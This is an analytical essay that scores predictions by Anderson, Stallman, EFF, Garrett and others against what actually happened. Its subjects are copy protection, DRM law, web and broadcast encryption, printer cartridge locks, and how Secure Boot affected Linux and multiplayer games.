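Each resolution has its own key, so the service can give a device the key to the low-resolution version and withhold the key to the high-resolution one. Google's Widevine system assigns devices security levels for this purpose. At the top level, L1, decryption and picture processing happen inside a protected part of the hardware. At L3 they happen in ordinary software, where a skilled owner may be able to extract the key. Netflix sends standard definition to a phone that has only L3, however good its screen. On a Windows PC, Netflix's 4K streams require an approved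 browser or app, a recent graphics processor and an up-to-date version of HDCP.

Anderson described nearly this arrangement in 2003. The scheme meant to protect a law firm's contracts would also let Disney release *Snow White* only to approved players, perhaps at a dollar per viewing. All of that now exists, though the proof that a player is approved comes from the content decryption module (CDM) and the graphics hardware instead of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). It hasn't stopped piracy. Only one person has to extract the video, so high-resolution copies of new series usually reach pirate sites within hours, and the restrictions mostly affect people who pay.

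### A lock with a law behind it

A purely technical lock lasts until somebody breaks it and publishes the method. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which the US Congress passed in 1998, made breaking such locks illegal. Section 1201 forbids bypassing a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, or supplying tools to do so, even when the later use of the work would be lawful. Someone who does either for profit risks up to five years in prison for a first offence. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses, such as security research or some repairs, but an exemption doesn't allow anyone to sell the tools. The European Union's 2001 copyright directive requires member states to have similar laws.

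As a result, a company that wants to make a compatible player needs permission from whoever controls the keys. In 2009 a federal judge stopped RealNetworks from selling a program that copied DVDs to the buyer's own PC, even though the copies stayed encrypted and played only on a few authorised machines. Anderson also saw that manufacturers could use the law to protect products other than films. The PlayStation 2 used one chip both to check that memory cards came from Sony and to hold the encryption method for DVDs, so a rival who took the chip apart to make a cheaper card could face a copyright claim.

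Campaigners have not overturned the section. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, sued in 2016 on behalf of a security researcher and an inventor. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected its argument that the law violates free speech on its face.

### From a federal mandate to a private standard

The most direct attempt at control was the *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act* (2002), a bill that Senator Fritz Hollings and five colleagues introduced in March 2002. It defined a "digital media device" as any hardware or software that reproduces, displays or retrieves copyrighted works in digital form, which covers every PC and most programs. Manufacturers, consumer groups and copyright owners would get about a year to agree on a standard protection technology. If they failed, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates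 American broadcasting, would choose one. After that nobody could sell a new device without it, and anyone who removed it would face the DMCA's penalties. The bill also barred copyright owners from preventing viewers from recording broadcast or cable programmes for use at home, and each violation could cost them up to $2,500.

The next day CCIA (2002), a trade body for computer and telecoms companies, objected that manufacturers would need the FCC's written approval before improving a product. The bill never reached a vote. Anderson, who had named his "Fritz" chip after Hollings, reported the failure in August 2003 and added that "the Empire will be back". That prediction is too vague to score, but another attempt soon followed.

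In November 2003 the FCC adopted the "broadcast flag", a code in a digital television signal that marks a programme as not for redistribution. Receivers made from 1 July 2005 would have to obey it. Studios and broadcasters had told the FCC that without such protection their most valuable programmes would move to pay television. The FCC conceded that mass copying was not imminent, but wanted to act before it became so. According to Converge Digest, the FCC also promised that consumers would still be able to make digital copies. EFF, which helped lead the legal challenge, said the rule would have ended the manufacture of open hardware for receiving television.

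Nine library and consumer groups sued the FCC over its broadcast flag rule. To bring the case, they had to show that the rule would harm a specific person, and they found a librarian at North Carolina State University who helped a Spanish teacher put short clips of a Univision programme online for distance students. In *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2005), the judges struck the rule down eight weeks before it was due to take effect. They held that the FCC could regulate a television set only while it was receiving a broadcast, and the flag acted only afterwards. They did not rule on whether the flag was a good idea or fitted copyright law. Congress could have given the FCC the missing power but did not.

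TV Tech's *Appeals Court Strikes Down Broadcast Flag* reported a warning from the head of the broadcasters' association that viewers might lose "the very best programming" without the flag. Much expensive drama has since moved to streaming services, but subscription income is enough to explain that without any copying. American football, the country's most popular programming, is still on free television. Lon.TV's *ATSC 3.0 Update* (2026), a post on a blog that campaigns against encrypted broadcasting, notes that the league's contracts with CBS, Fox and NBC run to 2033.

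Hollywood had more success with a voluntary standard. Websites used to play protected films through plug-ins such as Flash and Silverlight. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) replaced them with commands that a web page uses to pass licence messages, through the browser, between a streaming service and a CDM. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the web's technical standards, took up the proposal, and in May 2013 EFF filed a formal objection. EFF predicted that other rights holders would demand the same privilege, which could lead to a web where people could not save images or block advertisements and where new browsers needed permission from content companies.

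That October, EFF added uncopyable text and hidden program code to the list, while admitting that it did not expect every proposal to succeed. It argued that font companies, which had asked for locks five years earlier and failed, could now ask again and cite the W3C's ruling that protected content was within its scope. A group that wanted to hide the code of web applications had already formed. On a W3C mailing list, Apple's David Singer answered that each request would get its own hearing and that "it's not an automatic slippery slope". A participant who signed as Mark (2013) added that browser makers decide what goes on the web, and that none had shown interest in locking images or text.

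Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor and the W3C's director, approved EME in July 2017. InfoQ (2017) reported that he judged it better for users' security, privacy and accessibility than the alternatives. EFF had offered to drop its opposition if members promised not to use laws like section 1201 against researchers and others who broke no other law. The W3C's leaders refused, and EFF forced the first appeal in the organisation's history. Members backed the director by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions, and EFF resigned the day the W3C published the standard. W3C (2017) said that EME did not mandate DRM, that no browser had to include it, and that open-source browsers could use it.

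Nine years later, the W3C has no standard for locking text, pictures or code, and every major browser can still save an image and display a page's source. Ad blockers lost ground in 2025, when Google Chrome dropped the extension system that the strongest ones used, but that change was unrelated to EME, and weaker blockers still work in Chrome. Singer and Mark were right that EME would not lead to the wider restrictions EFF warned about.

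EFF was closer to right about new browsers. Anyone may implement the EME commands, but they are of little use without a CDM, and the companies that own the widely used CDMs choose who gets one. In 2019 the developer Samuel Maddock reported that Google had taken four months to refuse him its CDM, Widevine, for an open-source browser. Without it, his browser could not play Netflix. The W3C's assurance about open source is therefore accurate for the EME commands but not for the CDMs that decrypt commercial films.

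The technology also spread to broadcast television, which wasn't on EFF's list. In 2017 the W3C printed a congratulatory message from the Advanced Television Systems Committee, which said that its new broadcast standard, ATSC 3.0, incorporated EME. American stations now use ATSC 3.0 alongside the older signal, and many encrypt it even though the channels are free. A private body, the ATSC 3.0 Security Authority (A3SA), certifies the receivers. *SiliconDust Continues Push for Dropping 3.0 Encryption During Nationwide EAS Test* (Kurz, 2026) reports that HDHomeRun tuner boxes cannot decode the encrypted channels because A3SA will not certify them.

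TV Tech's *FCC Plots a Murky Roadmap for the NextGen TV Transition* quotes the FCC's finding that stations began to encrypt signals they had previously sent unencrypted, and that many viewers lost channels on equipment they had bought to receive them. Lon.TV's *The FCC Listened to You* adds that the FCC asked whether the encryption undermines the right to record at home. The FCC document, from October 2025, also records a complaint by the broadcaster Weigel that certified televisions will not show even an unencrypted station unless it holds an A3SA certificate, which costs $998 a year. That would give a private body a say over which licensed stations viewers can watch. As of March 2026, the FCC had not decided on encryption.

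In June the dispute extended to emergency alerts. *A3SA Disputes Weigel Assertions that NextGen TV Threatens EAS* (Winslow, 2026) reports A3SA's reply that the problem lay in how two devices had implemented the DRM. SiliconDust, which makes the HDHomeRun, asked stations to switch off encryption for the national alert test on 17 November. The broadcasters' association opposed this, saying it would defeat the purpose of an end-to-end test. According to Radio & Television Business Report's *Silicondust* (2026), three services complied and most encrypted ones did not. Private encryption can stop people from receiving a programme at all, whereas the broadcast flag would have limited what they did with it afterwards. Because the encryption is private, no court has had a rule to strike down.

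### How music lost its locks

Anderson expected much the same for songs. He imagined CDs that would play only three times and sell for a third of the price, music that nobody could lend, and collections that would vanish if the owner stopped paying for player upgrades.

Record companies and their partners did try such controls. In 2005 Sony BMG sold CDs that secretly installed copy-protection software on Windows PCs. The software hid itself, and virus writers used it to hide their own programs. Sony recalled the discs. Microsoft's Zune music player, launched in 2006, let people send each other songs that expired after three plays or three days. The Zune never became a serious rival to the iPod, and few owners knew anyone else they could send a song to.

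Apple's iTunes Store sold songs with a lock called FairPlay, which Apple would not license to other stores. The iPod could not play songs with any other lock, so rival stores could sell to iPod owners only if their music had no lock. The record companies had insisted on protection, and it had left them dependent on Apple, which charged 99 cents for every song even when they wanted a different price. In February 2007 Apple's Steve Jobs published an open letter pointing out that online stores had sold fewer than 2 billion protected songs in 2006, while the record companies had sold more than 20 billion unprotected ones on CD. EMI gave up protection that spring. Amazon opened a store for unprotected music in September and was selling songs from all four major companies by January 2008. In January 2009 Apple also had agreements with all four to sell unprotected songs, and in exchange it accepted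 three different prices.

Anderson gave part of the explanation in 2003, when he wrote that far-sighted people in the music industry were "starting to get scared" that Microsoft would take a percentage of all their sales. He named the wrong company, and he did not say that the industry might drop copy protection to avoid this.

Some buyers lost songs because music stores closed, not because they missed a payment. In 2008 Microsoft and Yahoo announced that they would switch off the licence servers for stores they had closed, so customers would be unable to move their purchases to a new PC. Yahoo offered compensation, and Microsoft postponed the shutdown after protests.

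Subscription services have since added new copy protection to music. Spotify and its competitors encrypt the songs that subscribers download, and the files stop working when the subscription ends. In 2024, streaming brought in 84% of the American record industry's revenue and downloads about 2%, according to the industry's own figures. So the 2009 victory over copy protection applies to only a small part of today's music. A strict reader could still judge Anderson wrong, because he was writing about songs people had bought, and those files continue to play.

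Anderson thought regional coding might stop someone from watching the Polish version of a film on a PC bought outside Europe. Streaming services do show different films in different countries, but they go by where the viewer's internet connection appears to be, not where the PC was bought.

### Books that can't be lent

The oldest warning in this section is "The Right to Read", a short story that Richard Stallman, founder of the free-software movement, published in a computer scientists' magazine in February 1997. In Stallman (1997), a student named Dan is afraid to lend his computer to a classmate because she might read his books, and letting someone else read them is a crime. A monitor in every book reports who reads it, when and where, to an office called Central Licensing. Another student is in prison for having a debugger, a tool for inspecting programs, because people can use debuggers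 to bypass the monitor. Free operating systems are illegal for the same reason, and libraries that offer free scholarly reading are "a dim memory".

The story takes place in 2047, and Stallman wrote in a note to it that such a world could take about 50 years to arrive. He also wrote that the Clinton administration or publishers had already proposed most of the laws in the story. The idea that the FBI and Microsoft would keep the master passwords to personal computers was, he said, his own extrapolation. The predictions are not due for another 21 years, and progress toward them so far is uneven.

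The strongest evidence for Richard Stallman's prediction in "The Right to Read" concerns lending. People can lend or resell a paper book, but the buyer of a Kindle book gets a licence, and the file opens only on devices registered to the buyer's account. For some years Amazon let American customers lend certain titles once, for 14 days, and then withdrew the option. Public libraries lend e-books, often under licences that expire after a set period or number of loans. The Internet Archive lent scans of printed books it owned, one reader at a time, until publishers sued, and in 2024 an appeals court held that this infringed copyright. Dan, the student in Stallman's story, would be breaching Amazon's terms by lending a Kindle book, but that would not make him a criminal.

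Some of the monitoring Stallman predicted has also arrived. Amazon records how far its customers have read in a book so that they can continue on another device. In 2014 a blogger found that Adobe's e-book software, which many libraries relied on for DRM, was sending Adobe unencrypted reports of what people read. Adobe said it needed the data to check licences, which is close to the purpose of the monitor Stallman imagined.

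His darkest forecasts have mostly not come true. Debuggers and free operating systems are legal and widespread. The closest case is that of Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer whom the FBI arrested in Las Vegas in 2001 over a program that removed copy protection from Adobe's e-books. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against him, and in 2002 a jury acquitted his employer. Free access to scholarship has grown, partly because funders such as the US National Institutes of Health now require it for the research they pay for.

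Anderson warned that courts could order books to be "unpublished" after sale. In July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles and refunded the price, after learning that the company selling those editions did not have the rights. A student who lost his notes along with the novel sued, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive, called the deletion "stupid". In the settlement Amazon promised not to delete American customers' books again except in a few situations, including under a court order. The capability Anderson described therefore existed within six years of his warning, on the bookseller's own device, though no court is known to have ordered such a deletion.

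Since then control has tightened, with one exception. In February 2025 Amazon removed the option to download purchased books to a computer and copy them to a Kindle by cable, which had also been the easiest way to keep a backup outside Amazon's control. In January 2026 it began letting customers download unprotected files of books whose author or publisher had chosen to sell them without DRM.

Anderson also expected that e-book locks would stop blind people from using software that reads the screen aloud. The prediction was partly right. When Amazon added a read-aloud feature to the Kindle in 2009, authors' representatives objected, and Amazon let publishers turn it off for individual titles. Since June 2025, European Union law has required that DRM on e-books not block accessibility features.

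### Printer ink

Modern ink cartridges often have a chip that proves who made them. The printer sends the chip a number, the chip computes an answer with a secret key, and the printer refuses to print if the answer is wrong. Anderson dated this existing practice to a 1996 Xerox printer and used it as evidence of what software companies would do once trusted computing made it easy to tie products together in this way.

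He did forecast a remedy in Europe, where a directive would oblige member states to outlaw, by the end of 2007, chips designed to prevent recycling. He contrasted this with the United States, where a court had barred the sale of chips that let other companies' cartridges work in Lexmark printers. The outcome was nearly the reverse. A US appeals court threw out the Lexmark injunction in 2004, finding that the company could not use the DMCA to keep rivals out of the cartridge business. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that Lexmark could not use its patents against companies that refilled cartridges it had already sold. The European directive left room for exceptions, and printers that reject rival cartridges are still on sale in Europe.

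Makers then relied less on lawsuits and more on updates. On one day in September 2016, firmware that HP had sent out earlier made many of its printers stop working with other brands of ink. HP apologised for explaining this badly and offered firmware without the restriction, but kept the system, called Dynamic Security, for later models. It settled an American class action for $1.5 million, and Italy's competition authority fined it €10 million in 2020. A second American settlement, in 2025, gave customers no money but let owners of certain models decline the updates. Refilled cartridges that reuse an HP chip still work.

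In January 2024 HP's chief executive, Enrique Lores, defended the cartridge checks by saying that a cartridge could carry a virus into the printer and then the network. Researchers working with HP had demonstrated such an attack, but there are no public reports of one affecting a customer. The commercial restriction came more than 25 years before this security justification, the reverse of the usual warning that security features will become commercial restrictions.

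### Why the results differ

The law was much the same for songs, films and books, so it cannot explain the differences in their copy protection. It made copy protection last where sellers wanted it, and whether they wanted it depended mostly on who gained from it.

Copy protection on music strengthened Apple against the record companies, which lost little by removing it because they were already selling the same songs unprotected on CD. Film studios had no equivalent of the CD, since DVDs were encrypted from the start. They also sold to several competing services, none of which could dictate terms as Apple had. Device makers accepted Hollywood's conditions because a phone or television that couldn't play Netflix well would be hard to sell.

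Amazon's hold over book publishers resembled Apple's over the record companies, and the Kindle could read unprotected files. The science-fiction publisher Tor dropped DRM in 2012 for roughly that reason. The large publishers mostly fought Amazon over prices and kept DRM, perhaps because paper books had never been as easy to copy as CDs. With printer ink, there is no separate supplier to bargain with the printer maker, because the same company sells the cartridges and earns its profit on them. Buyers find out about the cartridge restrictions after they have chosen a printer.

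Subscriptions reduce resistance to copy protection in all these markets. People who buy a song object when it stops playing, but few subscribers to a service with a hundred million songs expect to keep any of them.

### Scores

Stallman's grades will not be final until 2047, so the table shows his grades so far. It lists the forecasts about free television and European cartridge law as "other" because they are neither warnings nor assurances about lock-in. It leaves out the FCC's promise about home copying because the broadcast flag never took effect.

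| Type | Source | Claim | Due | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Stallman | Lending a book becomes a crime | 2047 | Not yet due: licences restrict lending, but it is no crime |
| Warning | Stallman | Books report who reads them | 2047 | Not yet due: partly true already |
| Warning | Stallman | Debuggers and free operating systems are illegal | 2047 | Not yet due: no sign of it |
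| Warning | Stallman | Free scholarly reading disappears | 2047 | Not yet due: the trend is the opposite |
| Warning | Anderson | Studios release films only to approved players | No date | Came about by another route: CDMs and graphics hardware |
| Warning | Anderson | Shops sell music that plays only three times | No date | Did not come true |
| Warning | Anderson | Songs vanish when payments stop | No date | Came about by another route: subscriptions |
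| Warning | Anderson | Region locks depend on where the PC was bought | No date | Came about by another route: checks on the viewer's connection |
| Warning | Anderson | Courts have e-books removed after sale | No date | Partly true: Amazon removed two titles, without a court order |
| Warning | Anderson | E-book locks shut out blind readers | 2003 | Partly true: publishers could silence the Kindle's voice |
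| Other | Anderson | EU states outlaw chips that prevent cartridge recycling | 2007 | Did not come true |
| Other | Studios and broadcasters | The best programmes leave free television without the flag | No date | Partly true: much drama left, football stayed |
| Warning | EFF | Locks spread to web text, images and code | No date | Did not come true |
| Warning | EFF | New browsers need permission from DRM companies | No date | Partly true: only for protected video |
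| Assurance | Singer and Mark | Video locks do not lead to locks on images and text | No date | Came true so far |
| Assurance | W3C | Open-source browsers can use EME | No date | Partly true: not for commercial films without a licensed CDM |

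## Secure Boot and the warning that PCs would stop running Linux

Anderson's forecast about free software rested on the TPM, which cannot stop a PC from loading software. Secure Boot, which can, reached ordinary PCs with Windows 8 in October 2012. In 2011, some Linux developers had warned that new PCs would not start Linux, a free operating system that many people install on PCs that came with Windows.

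Secure Boot is older than Windows 8. Guidance from the U.S. Department of Defense traces it to the 2006 edition of UEFI, the standard for the firmware that replaced the PC's original BIOS. Secure Boot is meant to stop bootkits, malicious programs that start before the operating system and so escape antivirus software.

### From the firmware to the Linux kernel

The firmware of a PC with Secure Boot contains a hierarchy of keys, which Microsoft describes in its instructions to manufacturers:

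- The *platform key* belongs to the PC maker. Whoever has its private half can change the next set of keys or turn Secure Boot off.
- The *key enrollment keys* belong to companies that may edit the two lists below. Microsoft requires PC makers to include one of its own, so that it can later approve new systems or block harmful ones.
- The *allowed list* contains the keys and hashes of software that may start.
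- The *revoked list* contains those that may not, and it overrides the allowed list.

Microsoft has two main entries on the allowed list of a typical PC. It uses one certificate to sign Windows and another to sign other companies' start-up software, including the code on graphics cards. Linux depends on the second. On a PC that trusts only Microsoft's certificates, a system such as Ubuntu or Fedora starts like this:

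1. The firmware checks a small program called shim, finds Microsoft's signature and runs it.
2. Shim contains the public key of the organisation that distributes this version of Linux. It uses that key to check the boot loader, usually GRUB, which finds the operating system on the disk.
3. GRUB asks shim to check the kernel, the core of Linux, and then starts it.
4. The kernel checks the signatures of the drivers it loads.

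Microsoft therefore has to sign only shim, which rarely changes, and the distributor signs each new GRUB and kernel. An owner who builds their own kernel can create a key and register it with shim. The owner must confirm the key at the next restart, before any operating system is running, so malicious software can't approve its own key.

### The warnings and Microsoft's reply

None of this existed for Linux in 2011, when Microsoft told PC makers that machines with the Windows 8 logo would have to ship with Secure Boot turned on. Makers could go without the logo, but LWN expected most to want it and the marketing money that probably came with it.

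Matthew Garrett, then a Linux developer at Red Hat, warned on his blog, mjg59, on 20 September 2011 that a PC with only Microsoft's and the PC maker's keys would not start a generic copy of Linux. Signing Linux would also be difficult, he wrote, because the GRUB boot loader's licence might oblige distributors to hand over their signing keys, people who built their own kernels would have no signature for them, and each distributor would have to persuade every PC maker to install its key. He thought it almost certain that some PCs would let users turn Secure Boot off and that others would not. He judged it too early to panic but "worth being concerned".

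Tony Mangefeste of Microsoft, who worked with PC makers, replied two days later in *Protecting the pre-OS environment with UEFI*. He wrote that Secure Boot was an industry standard, that it did not "lock out" other operating systems, and that "the customer is in control of their PC". He showed the settings menu of a Samsung tablet that Microsoft had given to developers, where Secure Boot could be turned off. But he also said that PC makers could choose how to offer this option, so the customer's control depended on the maker.

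In his next post on mjg59, Garrett pointed out that Microsoft had contradicted none of his facts, and that hardware companies had already told Red Hat that some machines would lack the switch. Microsoft's claim about the customer was true, he wrote, "if by 'customer' they mean 'hardware manufacturer'". He objected more deeply to Microsoft's bargaining power. Windows ran on well over 90% of desktop PCs, so Microsoft could insist that every maker install its key, which neither Red Hat nor even Nvidia could do. Owners who couldn't control the keys couldn't refuse Windows either. Garrett wanted PCs to ship without keys, so that buyers could decide whether to install them.

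The warning spread in October. Red Hat and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, published recommendations for keeping users in control. Canonical's *White Paper* introduced them and welcomed UEFI itself. The Free Software Foundation (2011) said more bluntly that Secure Boot would deserve the name "Restricted Boot" if makers implemented it badly, because it could leave computers unable to run anything but Windows. The foundation asked makers to provide either a way to turn Secure Boot off or a sure way to install a free-software operating system. Its pledge, in the Free Software Foundation's *Signers* (2011), committed supporters not to buy or recommend machines that offered neither.

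### One rule for Intel and the opposite for ARM

By December 2011 Microsoft had stopped letting PC makers decide whether owners could turn off Secure Boot. Neowin's *Will Windows 8 ARM block Linux from booting* reproduced a clause from the certification terms Microsoft posted that month, and the 2013–14 edition of Microsoft's *Windows Hardware Certification Requirements for Client and Server Systems* contains the same rules. On PCs with Intel-type processors, makers had to let a person at the machine switch Secure Boot off without the maker's secret key. They also had to provide a "Custom Mode", in which the owner could edit Secure Boot's lists or delete every key, including Microsoft's. They could not let any program turn Secure Boot off, since malicious software would then do so.

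Custom Mode gave owners most of what Garrett had asked for, except that they had to undo Microsoft's choice instead of making their own. Few would have learned this from Microsoft, whose *Secure Boot Overview* said that only the manufacturer could edit a PC's list.

On devices with ARM processors, the type found in phones and tablets, Microsoft forbade both Custom Mode and the off switch. This undercut the security case for the lock, because Microsoft could hardly demand Custom Mode on one type of computer if it thought the mode dangerous, as Williamson (2012) observed in *Microsoft confirms UEFI fears, locks down ARM devices*. Williamson was a lawyer at the Software Freedom Law Center, which gives legal help to free-software projects. He suggested that the rules differed because, on ARM, Microsoft had different partners, no owners of older Windows versions to annoy, and too small a share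 of mobile devices to attract competition regulators.

The second reason seems the strongest for Intel PCs. Secure Boot also blocked Windows 7, which many companies still installed on new machines, so Microsoft's business customers needed a way to turn Secure Boot off as much as Linux users did. Williamson's explanation fits the facts, but Microsoft never confirmed it, and protest may also have played a part.

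Williamson predicted that an ARM device sold with Windows 8 would never run another operating system unless a preinstalled key allowed it or somebody found a security hole. Qualcomm had just announced ARM laptops, and he thought they might be the first PCs that could never run anything but Windows.

For Intel PCs, the outlook improved within a year. Microsoft agreed to sign other systems' boot loaders, and Garrett told a Linux security conference that users would be able to start Linux on Windows 8 machines, as Edge (2012) reported in *LSS*. That November, Garrett released a signed shim that any distributor could use. He later added a note to his second post on mjg59 saying that the worst case "did not come to pass". He credited the option to turn Secure Boot off, the owner's right to replace the keys, and Microsoft's willingness to sign, all of which Microsoft could withdraw.

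### The off switch becomes optional

In March 2015, Microsoft withdrew its guarantee that PC users could turn off Secure Boot. PC Perspective's *Microsoft changes Secure Boot rules with Windows 10 could mean OS lockout* (2015) reported that makers of Windows 10 machines would still have to ship them with Secure Boot on, but could decide whether to include an off switch. OSnews' *Windows 10 to make the Secure Boot alt OS lock out a reality* predicted that the next step, "of course", would be to ban the switch. TechRadar's *Microsoft's Windows 10 secure boot ruling spells trouble for Linux lovers, dual-booters* predicted that running Windows 10 alongside another operating system would become incredibly hard.

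Microsoft's published wording was a little narrower than these reports suggested. In a discussion among Fedora developers, Peachy (2020) quoted the terms for the 2004 version of Windows 10, which made both the off switch and Custom Mode optional "for devices that are designed to always boot with a specific secure boot configuration". Microsoft did not define such devices, so manufacturers could decide which ones qualified. Peachy guessed that the exception was aimed at ARM machines. Another participant had heard from friends that some big vendors' laptops offered neither option, but he named no models.

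The ban that OSnews expected has not happened. In 2026, according to Microsoft's *Windows 11 and Secure Boot*, a PC must support Secure Boot to qualify for Windows 11 but does not need to have it turned on. The steps in Microsoft's *Disabling Secure Boot* include setting it to Disabled "if possible".

A less publicized change mattered more to Linux. Microsoft had only advised makers of Intel-type PCs to consider including its second certificate, the one used to verify shim. In 2022 it required makers of "Secured-core" PCs, a line with extra protection aimed mainly at businesses, to disable that certificate by default. Garrett found out when a new Lenovo ThinkPad would not start Linux. Owners can still run Linux on such a machine, but they first have to find the setting that enables the certificate.

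### How the ARM lock ended

Windows RT, the version of Windows 8 for ARM tablets, accepted new programs only from Microsoft's store. The tablets sold badly, and in July 2013 Microsoft wrote off $900 million on unsold stock of its own model, the Surface RT. By early 2015 nobody was making them, and Microsoft never offered Windows 10 for them. In 2016 two researchers published a way around Secure Boot on the tablets, using a signed debugging policy that Microsoft had left on some devices by mistake, and hobbyists have since run Linux on a few of them. Williamson was right about these tablets, including his exception for a security hole.

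His larger fear, about laptops, did not come true. When Microsoft returned to ARM in December 2017, it wanted machines that would replace ordinary laptops and run ordinary Windows programs, and makers let users turn Secure Boot off on them. Microsoft's *Secure Boot Test* checks that makers can deploy customised Secure Boot settings on both ARM and Intel-type computers, though Microsoft had once banned such settings on ARM. Microsoft has since published newer terms, most recently for Windows 11 versions 25H2 and 26H1 in its *Windows Hardware Compatibility Program Specifications and Policies*. Laptops with Qualcomm's Snapdragon X processor, on sale since 2024, carry the Windows 11 logo and let users turn Secure Boot off, so the old ban cannot still apply.

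Microsoft has not explained the reversal. The most likely reason is commercial, since Windows RT had shown that buyers didn't want a PC with a phone's restrictions. No court or regulator forced the change. In 2013 a Spanish association of Linux users complained to the European Commission about Secure Boot, but the Commission took no public action.

### Which PCs cannot run Linux

Nobody appears to have published a count of PCs that cannot run Linux. The number is probably small, because a maker must omit the Secure Boot off switch, Custom Mode and Microsoft's second certificate to keep Linux out. A PC without the off switch still starts Ubuntu or Fedora if it accepts that certificate. Windows RT tablets lacked all three. The evidence for Intel-type PCs that lack all three is mostly second-hand, like the report in the Fedora discussion.

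Missing drivers are now the more common obstacle to running Linux. The German company Tuxedo, which sells PCs with Linux installed, gave up on its Snapdragon X laptop in November 2025 after about 18 months of work. It could not get features such as battery life and firmware updates to an acceptable standard, problems unrelated to Secure Boot. On PCs in general, Linux has been gaining users. In October 2025, its share of computers in the monthly survey by Steam, the largest shop for PC games, passed 3% for the first time.

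### Games that demand Secure Boot

The companies that refused service were makers of multiplayer games, not the banks and film studios that critics had expected. An anonymous commenter on Garrett's first post on mjg59 predicted this ten years before it happened, on 21 September 2011: "New games will probably start requiring secure boot anyway so you can't cheat."

Cheaters alter a game's memory, for instance to see opponents through walls. Anti-cheat software looks for these changes from inside the Windows kernel, but a cheat that starts before Windows can hide from it, just as a bootkit hides from antivirus software. Secure Boot blocks such programs unless they exploit a flaw in software with a valid signature. Because an altered Windows could falsely report that Secure Boot is on, some games also require a TPM, whose signed record of the start-up is much harder to fake.

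| Game | Requirement | From |
|---|---|---|
| Valorant (Riot Games) | Secure Boot and TPM 2.0, on Windows 11 only | September 2021 |
| Battlefield 2042 (Electronic Arts) | Secure Boot | May 2025 |
| Battlefield 6 (Electronic Arts) | Secure Boot and TPM 2.0 | October 2025 |
| Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 (Activision) | Secure Boot and TPM 2.0 | November 2025 |

Epic Games requires the same of Fortnite tournament players. Christian Buhl, Battlefield 6's technical director, said in 2025 that he wished the game did not need the rule, because it kept out some players whose PCs could not meet it.

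For people who use only Linux, these requirements changed little, because the games' anti-cheat software already excluded them. League of Legends ran unofficially on Linux until Riot added a Windows-only anti-cheat driver in 2024. That October, Electronic Arts blocked Linux from Apex Legends, arguing that cheaters used it to avoid detection. Neither company needed Secure Boot to do this. Turning on Secure Boot would not get Linux players back in either, because an owner can sign a modified kernel and register the key with shim, and the PC will then start that kernel as properly signed even if the modification is a cheat. To prevent this, a game company would have to approve particular kernels, which is the arrangement Anderson described in 2003 for protected files.

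The requirements do affect people who keep both Windows and Linux on one PC. Anyone who turned Secure Boot off to run Linux must turn it on again to play. Ubuntu and Fedora will still start, but users of distributions without a signed shim, such as Arch Linux, have to create and install their own keys. Others may have to sign drivers themselves, as owners of Nvidia graphics cards often do.

When a game refuses to run without Secure Boot, that is step 3 of lock-in, refusal by a service, and arguably also step 5. Microsoft introduced Secure Boot to protect owners from malicious software, but these games use it to protect other players from cheating by the owner. Many players want that protection, and they can still play other games with Secure Boot switched off.

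### One company's certificates

Microsoft listed expiry dates in June and October 2026 for the certificates it issued in 2011, along with a 2023 replacement for each. The expiry affected nearly every Windows PC sold since 2012. It also affected Linux, because the certificate behind shim was among those expiring in June.

PCs kept working after those dates. Firmware generally ignores a certificate's expiry date when it checks a boot loader, so software with an old signature still starts. But Microsoft can no longer use the old certificates to sign new boot software or new entries for the revoked list. A PC without the replacement certificates therefore misses later fixes to its start-up protection, a state Microsoft calls "degraded".

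Microsoft delivered the replacements through Windows updates. According to a notice that itelio republished, the gradual rollout began with the October 2025 security update. It added the new certificates to the allowed list, which Microsoft can do with its own key. Replacing Microsoft's key enrollment key also required a signature made with each PC maker's platform key. Microsoft's *Secure Boot Certificate updates* gave companies instructions for updating many machines, and in 2026 Microsoft extended a tool for this to older versions of Windows. On some PCs, firmware faults prevented the update until the maker fixed them, and makers that no longer publish firmware will not provide a fix.

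PCs without Windows didn't get the new certificates through this automatic process, so their owners had to get them through Linux's firmware updater or from the PC maker. Linux distributors also had to support both PCs that trust only the 2011 certificate and PCs that trust only the 2023 one. The first group can't start a shim signed only with the 2023 certificate, and the second can't start an old installation disc.

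An earlier mistake by Microsoft did stop Linux from starting on some PCs. In August 2024 a Windows update made shim reject old versions of GRUB because they had known security holes. Microsoft meant to spare PCs that also had Linux, but its check missed some. Owners could get around the problem by temporarily turning Secure Boot off with a switch that Microsoft had made optional for PC makers nine years earlier. Microsoft published a permanent fix in May 2025.

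### Scores

The table leaves out the Free Software Foundation's warning because it was conditional. The foundation said computers *could* be limited to Windows if manufacturers implemented Secure Boot badly. The table also leaves out the most accurate forecast, a reader's prediction about games, because the scoring rules require a named author. None of the claims had a deadline.

| Type | Source | Claim | Made | Grade in December 2026 |
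|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Garrett | Some PCs ship without an off switch | 2011 | Came true: Windows RT tablets |
| Warning | Garrett | Windows 8 machines make installing Linux harder or impossible | 2011 | Partly true: harder on some PCs, impossible only on ARM tablets |
| Warning | Williamson | Windows 8 ARM devices never run another system, barring a preinstalled key or a security hole | 2012 | Came true, and researchers found the hole |
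| Warning | Williamson | ARM laptops can run only Windows | 2012 | Did not come true: they have off switches |
| Warning | OSnews | Microsoft bans the off switch | 2015 | Did not come true |
| Warning | TechRadar | Running another system beside Windows 10 becomes incredibly hard | 2015 | Did not come true |
| Assurance | Mangefeste | The customer is in control of the PC | 2011 | Partly true: on most Intel-type PCs, but not on Windows RT tablets |
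| Assurance | Mangefeste | PC makers choose how owners control Secure Boot | 2011 | Did not come true at first: Microsoft required an off switch on Intel-type PCs and banned it on ARM; makers have had the choice since 2015 |

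## Phone attestation and the proposal to extend it to the web

On PCs, the services that require proof of approved software are mostly games. On phones, they include banks, payment services and government identity apps. Seth Schoen of EFF described the mechanism in *Trusted Computing* (2003), when the dispute was still about PCs. He found uses for all four features Microsoft was planning and dismissed the common fear that the new PCs would not run old programs. He objected mainly to remote attestation, because it would let service operators reject any software they disliked.

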